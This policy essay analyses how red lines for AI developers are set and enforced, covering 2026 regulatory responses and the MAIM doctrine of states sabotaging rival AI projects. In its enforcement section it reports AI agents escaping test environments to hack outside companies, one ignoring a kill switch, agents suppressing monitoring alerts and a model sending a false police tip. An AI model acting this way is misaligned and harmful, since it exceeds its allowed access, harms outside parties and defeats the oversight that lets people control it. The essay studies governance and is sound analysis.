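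Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It now relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

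Critics argue that a limit was never real if people move it when it starts to bind. David Manheim, writing about AI red lines in general, retold a joke about people whose reservoir has run too low, so they move the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down another five feet and call it "restructuring the baseline". He supports red lines that someone will enforce, but thinks that drawing more red lines without enforcement is at best unhelpful.

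Schelling's advice to lower expectations before a crisis offers Anthropic a partial defence. A company that knows it will not pause does less damage by saying so than by breaking its word later. But watchers who saw it drop one promise under competitive pressure have reason to doubt its other promises.

Limits tied to competitors can also become stricter. *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's current policy commits it to match a competitor's efforts to reduce the risks of highly capable models, and to delay deployment until it does. After OpenAI reportedly paused some of its training in August 2026, Charbel-Raphael called on Anthropic to announce a pause too, even for a week, to make the practice normal. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It is unclear whether it did so because of OpenAI, since it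 had security incidents of its own to deal with.

Under California's law, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its published policy, but it may change the policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore discourages secret breaches but still lets the developer change its limits publicly.

### Remedies and their costs

**Bright lines.** The simplest answer to a vague limit is a precise one. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI for deciding for itself whether its models have reached the threshold for improving themselves, although outside bodies test them for biological and cyber risks. It tentatively proposes a halt once a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by the testing organisation METR. Nobody can verify that threshold yet. METR said in May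 2026 that its measurements were unreliable for tasks that take a person more than 16 hours, and two months of full-time work is about 20 times that. Outside testers would have to build harder tests before anyone could enforce this limit. States that threatened to sabotage one another's AI projects, as the 2025 proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) suggests, would face a harder version of this verification problem.

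A precise line also lets challengers see what they can get away with. Guzansky, who studied American and Israeli red lines for Iran and Syria, argued that inflexible lines reveal when the deterrer will not act and encourage others to get around them while technically complying. He thought vaguer lines could deter as well, provided they were not bluffs. A regulator can combine precision and vagueness by stating exactly what it forbids but leaving the penalty open, though companies may then expect a light one.

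Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, warned that an adversary can ignore a public red line, though they did not think governments should stop drawing them. Altman thought a clear statement of policy was "no panacea" and often preferred a tripwire, such as the American garrison in West Berlin. A regulator's equivalent might be a licence that lapses automatically if a developer fails to file a test result. Officials would not have to decide whether a small breach is worth a fight, but a developer that made an honest mistake would lose its licence too.

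**Cumulative limits.** A regulator can measure every breach from the original limit instead of the last tolerated one. In the hacking test example, the second developer's score of 110 is slightly more than 10 points over the original limit, so the harm above that limit just exceeds the cost of a court case and the series of breaches ends there. The second developer will object that it is being punished for the first one's breach as well as its own, and that the first has kept its profit. The regulator could reduce this unfairness by announcing early that an unpunished breach is still illegal. It would also have to keep records across the whole industry, and any limit that was too strict at the start would remain so.

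**Graduated penalties.** Small breaches often go unpunished because the only available penalty is too large. If the regulator could impose a fine and lose only 2 units instead of 10, it would have reason to punish even the first 5-point step. Schelling observed that steady pressure can succeed where a dramatic act would provoke resistance, as when a landlord turns off the water instead of throwing the tenant out. In June 1945 French troops refused to leave a part of northern Italy that France hoped to annex. President Truman stopped sending supplies to the French army instead of attacking the troops, and they withdrew.

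Fining small breaches gives an agency with few staff many more cases to handle. The fines also have to rise with each repeat breach, or a developer that gains more than the fine will keep paying it. But if the rule counts only each developer's own breaches, ten developers that take one step each will all pay the lowest fine.

Schelling also suggested punishing small breaches unpredictably, which he compared to placing an occasional booby trap at random. If a developer gains 3 from a small step and would lose 100 in a full prosecution, a one-in-twenty chance of prosecution is enough to deter it. Random prosecution takes little enforcement capacity, but a court may refuse to let a regulator ruin one company for something 19 others did without punishment.

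**Scheduled review.** A regulator can set dates for reconsidering a limit and refuse to move it in between, so that a breach it lets pass in March does not become the standard in April. California's technology department must advise every year, from the start of 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions, and the European Commission can amend its threshold. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) proposes using records of AI incidents as evidence for refining and enforcing red lines. But such records show where a limit has failed only after something has gone wrong, and a company can exploit a gap until the next review. Every review also gives developers a chance to lobby for a looser limit. If officials raised the limit by 5 per cent a year, it would be 63 per cent higher after ten years, though they would have had to defend each increase in public.

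## First enforcement against AI developers, 2025–2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. An Anthropic model also gained access to three outside organisations without permission. cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reports that models from Google and Meta also got into other companies' systems during tests.

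By early December, California had sued OpenAI, and the European Commission and a US federal agency had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. No authority appears to have penalised any of the four companies over these incidents.

These developers chose how carefully to contain and monitor their agents. They did not choose to attack anyone, whereas the firm in the licensing example chose to release an untested model. A penalty can therefore prevent such incidents only by making developers more careful. Suppose better containment costs 20 and cuts the chance of an escape from 40 to 10 per cent. If the penalty for an escape is 100 and the developer has no other reason to take care, it will pay for the containment only if it thinks the chance of punishment after an escape is above two thirds.

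### The European Union

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Office sent its first formal requests for information before the end of the month. One set asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests are legally binding, and an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can bring a fine. If the answers are insufficient,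 the Office can run its own evaluation of a model.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. In October Euronews had described the Commission as investigating both companies, but in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) Virkkunen still speaks of investigations as a possible next step.

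The Commission appears to have issued no fine or formal decision against a developer under the AI Act by early December. In an open letter, three campaign groups urged the Commission to go beyond asking questions and use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission may not have the legal power to punish these incidents. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, other developers could infer nothing about the Commission's resolve from a failure to fine OpenAI, but they would still learn that they can test carelessly without risking a European fine.

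In July the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. These duties have little to do with agents escaping from tests, and the powers over general-purpose models took effect on time. But companies that had prepared for the original deadline spent money earlier than they needed to. Some of those that waited may do so again, although Legal 500 warns them not to count on another extension.

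### Washington

On 29 September the heads of Nvidia and several leading AI developers signed a White House accord promising "robust internal controls". The accord is voluntary and unenforceable. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development, and in 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The United States also declined to join a French proposal for a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026).

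The day after the signing, news broke that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In October it sent each company a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents, of more than 50 pages. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the agency also intends to question senior executives under oath. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. He also belongs to a White House task force on AI, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as aimed more at promoting American leadership in the industry than at regulating it.

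A developer could reasonably infer from the accord that the president does not want to punish anyone, and from the subpoenas that one of his agencies might. Both inferences can be correct, because an agency can enforce existing consumer law while the White House opposes new AI laws.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a Financial Times report cited by Uuk. The new Congress does not sit until January, and the president can veto its bills, so the result had no immediate effect on penalties. But a developer planning its safeguards for 2027 might now expect stricter laws.

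### California and other states

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which apply to businesses of every kind, so Bonta did not need a law written for AI to bring a case. California has had such a law since 2025, Illinois also has one, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

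Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also seeking $2,500 for each violation, as Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. If each incident counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which would hardly deter a large developer. If the court instead counted a million misled customers, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. Other developers cannot tell which penalty to expect until a judge decides how to count violations, and an order to change practices may worry them more than either penalty.

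OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. At least eight states have also sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to children and other users. Much of the threat OpenAI faces in the United States therefore comes from state officials, whom the White House does not control.

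### How long a penalty takes

The only completed penalty among these cases concerns privacy. Italy's data protection authority began investigating Character.AI, an American chatbot company, in November 2024 and opened formal sanction proceedings in January 2026. It fined the company that July, according to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*. Among other failings, the company had offered its service in Italian for more than a year with a privacy notice only in English.

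| Authority and company | Latest step | Time taken | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Character.AI | fine, July 2026 | 20 months from the start of the investigation | yes |
| FTC, OpenAI and Anthropic | subpoenas, October 2026 | 3 months from the Hugging Face attack | none |
| European Commission, OpenAI and Anthropic | further questions, November 2026 | nearly 4 months from the attack | none |
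| California, OpenAI | lawsuit, November 2026 | 4 months from the attack | none |

If the Commission took 20 months from its August requests, it would reach a decision in spring 2028. Even a determined authority needs time to establish what happened, so it would be too early to treat the lack of fines in December 2026 as a retreat. But developers may release several new models before they know the result.

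The Commission is trying to make slow enforcement less risky for itself. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. A developer could no longer escape a fine simply by delaying the case for five years, but the threat of a fine would do less to deter a company that cares mainly about the next two years.

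### Pauses are not penalties

By the end of August OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their training, and OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got past several safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent did not respond when someone activated its "kill switch".

No authority is known to have ordered these pauses. They may have cost the companies as much as a fine would, but each company decided when to stop and when to resume. At the time of the August pauses, the Commission already had its new powers, but California and the FTC had not yet issued their subpoenas. OpenAI may have feared lawsuits or wanted to fix a dangerous fault before another attack, and an outsider cannot tell which from the dates alone.

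Other developers can learn from a pause what OpenAI thinks of its own risks, but very little about any government's resolve. They would learn more about that resolve if an authority accepted a pause in place of a penalty. The consequence of an escape would then be an interruption whose length the responsible developer chooses, which would do little to encourage precautions beforehand.

### What a watching developer could infer

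Four developers had incidents of this kind, and California sued one of them. A fifth developer might conclude that it would have a one-in-four chance of being sued after such an incident. In the containment example, even if every lawsuit led to the full penalty of 100, better containment would save the developer an expected 7.5, which is less than the 20 it costs.

But the developer could also conclude that California sued OpenAI because OpenAI's incident was the worst. The developer would then have reason to be more careful than its competitors, which is why Lemos and Stein recommended punishing the worst violators. Bonta has not announced such a rule, but he has said that his office is "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*), which at least warns Anthropic that it could be next.

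The lawsuit also shows that California is willing to start a case, but not that it would bear the cost of a long one against a rich company. Other developers would learn more from a settlement with a small payment than they did from the filing.

Developers must also decide how much to disclose. In its complaint, California uses OpenAI's own publications against the company, including an October report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A competitor might conclude that it is safer to publish less, but the state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, and withheld the full list of incidents (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A government that wants honest reports could penalize hidden incidents much more heavily than reported ones.

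When several authorities can penalise a developer, it matters less whether any one of them backs down. If five authorities each have a 20 per cent chance of penalising a developer after an escape, and decide independently, the chance of at least one penalty is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. In the chain-store game, only the store can fight, so entrants have nobody to fear once it backs down. However, the actual authorities are not fully independent. If the federal government blocked state action on AI safety, several of the threats could disappear together.

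### How developers have responded

Little direct evidence shows that enforcement has changed developers' behaviour. No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed a model or improved its safeguards because of how a government treated a competitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace and new laws, but this does not show that he fears the existing ones. Virkkunen suggested in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that companies' warnings about dangerous AI could be partly marketing.

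Companies' lawyers are certainly watching. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, draws lessons for other developers from the August requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He contrasts the requests with the AI Office's very cooperative approach before August. Information about how an authority treats one developer therefore reaches others even when the authority does not name the recipients.

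New incidents since the summer do not show that deterrence failed. In October Anthropic's models tried to access several government websites, and one sent a false murder tip to police in Philadelphia, according to Engadget. Developers may have tightened their safeguards while their agents became better at getting around them. Closer monitoring could also raise the number of known incidents by revealing ones that companies would previously have missed.

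The more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries offer better evidence, because publishing is a deliberate choice. The duty to publish began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for ignoring it. During that year these companies neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Some may have had a valid excuse, since companies have longer to comply for models already on the market. If many of them publish now, before the Commission fines anyone, the threat of a fine will probably have been enough to persuade them. If they publish only after it fines one of them, that would be much stronger evidence that developers learn from one another's punishment.

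## Threats against AI projects: when is carrying one out worth the cost?

A government can sue or fine a developer within its reach. It can't do this to a project that a rival state protects, but it may still be able to wreck the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could use the threat of wrecking each other's projects to deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still hit back.

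### Who threatens whom, and over what

Under MAIM, a state that tries to use AI to gain lasting control over its rivals must expect one of them to sabotage its project first. The usual examples are the United States and China, but any rival able to disable the project could carry out the threat. Each state is therefore both a deterrer and a challenger. The measures escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, finally, attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

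Rivals need to know what would set off an attack. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without humans. A state might fear this because a rival's lead of a few months could grow until nobody could catch up.

A state that wrecks a dangerous AI project benefits at once by removing the danger, unlike a chain store that starts a price war. If that benefit alone justifies the attack, challengers should expect it whatever the state did in the past, much as Press's current calculus theory implies. Reputation matters mainly when the direct benefit is too small to justify the attack, because sabotage works badly or might start a war. Critics of MAIM have argued that both problems are serious.

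### Reasons to doubt the threat

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, doubted that a state could tell when a rival had crossed the line that would trigger sabotage. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so projects move in small steps towards a recursion, in which AI speeds up its own development, and no single step clearly justifies an attack. Inspections would help, but to obtain them a state would first have to threaten sabotage over a line it cannot yet monitor. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung thought that the early stages of this recursion were arguably already visible, which makes a sharp line even harder to draw.

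Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act, and that red lines need not be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to test that threshold. This restraint is weak evidence for MAIM, because a rival may have little to gain from blacking out American cities, whereas leading AI companies openly plan to automate their own research.

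Spies will make more mistakes when they have more projects to watch. If they have a 5 per cent chance each year of mistaking any given permitted project for a forbidden one, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is about 10 per cent with two permitted projects and 46 per cent with twelve. Mistakes weaken deterrence because they make it less safe to comply. Suppose a project would gain 30 by crossing the line and lose 100 in an attack, and the deterrer attacks 60 per cent of the projects that cross and 40 per cent of those that don't. Crossing adds only 20 to the project's expected loss, which is less than the 30 it would gain, so it has reason to cross.

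MIRI also doubted that sabotage could stop a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they can notice interference and go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued more slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, added that progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on any one site, so deterrence could slow AI but probably not halt it for good.

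Hendrycks and Khoja answered that states can cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years, and that the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily. They accepted that a determined state might race anyway, but argued that it would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push it towards safer ones.

Delaying the leading project achieves less when others are close behind. An attack that sets the leader back by a year postpones the danger by the full year if the next project is two years behind, but by only three months if the next project is three months behind, and the deterrer must then attack again. MIRI suggested drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the building of large data centres, which spies can see more easily. This also helps when there are many projects, because they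 all depend on a few chip makers. But cutting off the chips also punishes the projects that complied.

A state that could sabotage a rival's AI project might hold back for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, pointed out that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Washington might also mistake a sincere Chinese threat for a bluff. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the sabotage is meant to stop the project, not to avenge an attack. This answers some comparisons with nuclear deterrence, but the attacker would still have to fear the victim's response.

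*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts, who put a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of American AI among their ten most important priorities. The more convincing such a strategy became, the less believable a Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threat against an American project would be.

If several states feel threatened by the same project, each would rather that another attacked it. Suppose a state loses 50 by attacking, and every state loses 100 if nobody stops the project. As in the earlier volunteer's dilemma, a single threatened state would certainly attack, but the chance that anyone attacks falls to 75 per cent with two states and 58 per cent with five.

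Finally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that MAIM works only if the leaders of AI projects already believe in it. If each project's leaders independently have a 90 per cent chance of understanding the threat, the chance that they all do is 81 per cent with two projects and 28 per cent with twelve. More projects therefore make MAIM harder to run in several ways, even if every deterrer is sincere.

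### A rule for a single decision

Suppose a project has crossed the line anyway, and the deterrer must decide whether to do what it threatened. Carrying out the threat is worth it if

B + n × q × s × Δ × H > C

where

- B is the direct benefit of stopping or punishing this offender
- n is the number of watchers
- q is the chance that each watcher sees the penalty
- s is the share of those who see it that think the case resembles their own
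- Δ is the fall in the chance that such a watcher will commit the offence, compared with what it would do if the deterrer let the offender off
- H is the harm from each offence
- C is the cost of carrying out the threat, including the risk of retaliation.

Multiplying n by q and s gives the number of watchers who see the penalty and apply it to themselves. Multiplying that number by Δ gives the number of offences the penalty prevents on average, and multiplying again by H gives the harm avoided. The earlier licensing example is a special case in which all eleven watchers see the penalty and apply it to themselves.

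Nobody has measured these quantities for AI projects, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Let B = 0, n = 12, q = 0.6, Δ = 0.1, H = 100 and C = 50. If every watcher thinks the case resembles its own, the penalty prevents 0.72 offences on average. The reputational gain is then 72, which exceeds C, so the deterrer should act. If only half of the watchers think so, the gain falls to 36 and the deterrer should not act. The deterrer breaks even when about 69 per cent of watchers see the resemblance.

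The deterrer is equally determined and has the same number of watchers in both versions of this case, so similarity decides it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results on territorial disputes suggest that similarity also matters in practice, but we cannot use them to estimate s for a data centre.

A government that uses this rule has to estimate Δ for watchers it may know little about, and it will be tempted to overestimate, as American officials may have done over Vietnam. It can check its estimate by calculating how large Δ would have to be to justify carrying out the threat. With s at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, Δ would have to exceed 0.14.

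### What moves each term

**Similarity.** AI developers work under different governments, so they may learn little from a penalty against one of them. Suppose a government withdraws a domestic firm's licence, and seven of the twelve watchers are under its jurisdiction. If the five foreign watchers think the case doesn't apply to them, the reputational gain falls from 72 to 42, which is less than the cost. A state that sabotages a foreign project faces a similar problem, because a nuclear power may learn nothing from an attack on a country that cannot retaliate. A target's weakness lowers the cost of punishing it, but also limits what others learn from the punishment. An attack on a small state's data centre might cost only 20, but if just two of the twelve watchers think they are as vulnerable, the gain is 12.

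The risk of escalation that Wildeford and Delaney fear raises C, the cost of attacking. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war with losses of 10,000, C rises from 50 to 150, and a gain of 72 no longer justifies attacking. But someone who thinks each forbidden project would also do harm of 10,000 calculates a reputational gain of 7,200 and still attacks. When attacking and not attacking could both lead to disaster, the decision depends on a guess about each risk, and neither guess can be checked against past cases.

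A penalty may persuade watchers to hide or protect their projects instead of giving them up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles, and a state might fire at a data centre because it mistakenly believed its rival was training a forbidden model there. Hendrycks and Khoja viewed such protection more favourably, because a state that protects its project despite repeated warnings has revealed its intentions. With twelve watchers, however, one attack could prompt all twelve to strengthen their defences, making every later threat harder to carry out. The deterrer should include that loss in C.

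**Changes of leader.** The survey experiments found that a new leader inherits only part of a predecessor's reputation. If half of the twelve watchers will decide after an election, and the successor inherits half of the penalty's effect, the average Δ falls from 0.1 to 0.075 and the gain from 72 to 54. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) analysed the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. A promise from the present government might not reassure them, because its leaders can change and because the same leaders may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

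A threat to sabotage an AI project works better if the project's owners think they will be safe without it. A state that expects its rival to subjugate it has little reason to give up the one weapon that might prevent this, even if the rival reliably carries out its threats.

Reputation is valuable only if there will be later encounters. Patell and Guest note that states usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which a state with permanent dominance would no longer need to worry about. A project close to such dominance therefore has little reason to fear later penalties, and its rivals have little reason to think about their reputations. If this project's success would end the contest, the deterrer should decide by comparing B with C. The number of watchers hardly matters, because they would have no later chance to test the deterrer.

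The rule also needs changing if any one of the watchers could cause the disaster but it could happen only once. The rule adds up the harm from each offence, which makes sense for fines or stolen data, but a second project cannot end a contest that the first has already ended. Suppose each of twelve watchers independently has a 30 per cent chance of crossing the line, and a penalty lowers it by 6 points (0.6 × 0.1) to 24 per cent. The chance that at least one crosses falls only from 98.6 to 96.3 per cent. With H at 100, the reputational gain is about 2, instead of the 72 that the rule gives.

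If each watcher had started with a 10 per cent chance of trying, the same penalty would have lowered the chance of disaster by 33 percentage points, from 72 to 39 per cent. So when any one project could do irreversible harm, a deterrer gains little by frightening many of them slightly, unless most were already unlikely to try.

### Penalties that nobody sees

Much of the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues envision under MAIM would happen in secret. A saboteur could damage a training run so subtly that its owner would blame a software fault. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want states' readiness to sabotage one another to be common knowledge, and an undetected attack adds nothing to that knowledge.

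Hendrycks and Khoja argued that deterrence doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur, since the risk of sabotage is enough. This is right if watchers know that sabotage took place. A developer that hears of three recursion projects failing suspiciously may hesitate to start a fourth, whoever was responsible. But the failures give it no reason to fear any particular state. If Beijing was responsible and nobody knows it, watchers who doubt Beijing's resolve will keep doubting it, and they may attribute the attack to Washington.

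If nobody notices the sabotage, q is zero. Watchers who saw the project cross the line will think the deterrer let it go, so the deterrer loses as much reputation as if it had done nothing.

The table compares covert and public penalties using the same values of q, Δ and H as before. It assumes that either kind of attack brings a direct benefit of 20, and that a public attack costs 50 and a covert one 15. The covert attack costs less because the victim can ignore it, and so has less need to retaliate.

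| Penalty | Watchers | Share who think the case resembles theirs | Reputational gain | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | any number | any share | 0 | 5 |
| Public | 1 | all | 6 | −24 |
| Public | 12 | half | 36 | 6 |
| Public | 12 | all | 72 | 42 |

Making a penalty public has an extra downside of 35, but each watcher who thinks the case resembles its own adds 6 to the value of publicity. A public penalty is better if there are at least six such watchers; otherwise a covert one is better. Secrecy has a strong appeal in a contest between two states with nobody else to impress, but it wastes most of what the penalty could achieve when there are many projects.

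As a middle course, a deterrer can tell other governments privately what it did. They may believe it, especially if their own spies can confirm it, but a start-up is unlikely to hear of it. Gekker and colleagues recommended a detailed, mostly classified plan for responding to attacks on American AI, and a short, deliberately less specific public statement. They thought the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving it in public. Watchers with good intelligence services might therefore learn a lesson that other watchers miss.

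Secrecy also preserves the deterrer's methods of sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, asked whether repeated sabotage would eventually fail because each side would strengthen its defences and use up its methods. A public attack on one project would show the other twelve which weakness to repair. If the deterrer has only three methods that work, it should count the loss of one as part of C.

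A secret attack can also mislead its victim about its chances in a confrontation. Rendall and colleagues warned that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems, so that both sides expected to win. The victim might have backed down if it had known, so a saboteur that hides the penalty it has carried out loses the deterrent effect.

Covert penalties suit a deterrer that wants to stop one project and expects few others like it, or that could not survive the retaliation for an open attack. A regulator acting against a firm in its own country has much less reason for secrecy, since the firm cannot retaliate with military force. The regulator might still settle quietly to avoid a trial, but the penalty would then lose most of its effect on other firms.

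### A few firm threats or many weak ones

Hendrycks and Khoja recommended starting with small acts of sabotage and increasing them if the rival carried on. If other communication had failed, the rival would learn from the early attacks that it had crossed a line. Gradual escalation gives the rival time to stop and the deterrer a chance to avoid war. Each step also requires less sacrifice from the deterrer, which makes it easier to believe that the deterrer will take the next one.

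A small penalty may deter nobody. If a project gains 30 by crossing the line, a certain loss of 10 will not stop it, and neither will seeing other projects lose 10 each. The penalty helps only if it leads watchers to expect a larger one. A small attack gives them little reason to expect this, because a state that would never risk war could also carry one out. An attack that risks real retaliation is better evidence of resolve because such a state would avoid it, but that risk also makes the attack more dangerous.

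Payne's simulated nuclear crises offer a little support for this. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath he could observe. In the few cases where deterrence worked, the player making the threat had already shown that it would follow through. But the instructions given to the models may have made them unusually hard to deter.

A deterrer that makes more threats has more chances to break one. Suppose it threatens twelve projects, is 90 per cent likely to carry out each threat, and all twelve cross the line. The chance that it lets at least one off is 72 per cent. If it makes only two threats and is 99 per cent likely to carry out each, the chance is 2 per cent. Watchers who see eleven penalties and one failure may conclude that the deterrer spares certain kinds of offender and try to become one of them, though they should not conclude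 that it is weak.

A state that makes few threats leaves everything else unpunished. If it threatens only a fully automated research project, its rivals have no reason to stop at 90 per cent automation. If it threatens earlier steps as well, it will have to attack projects that may never have become dangerous, and its rivals will find it harder to believe that it would go to war over them. The better choice depends on how much time separates the last visible step from the disaster. If spies would see a recursion begin a year before its results arrived, the state would have time to carry out a single firm threat. With only two weeks' warning, it needs to draw an earlier line, even if that line is harder to defend.
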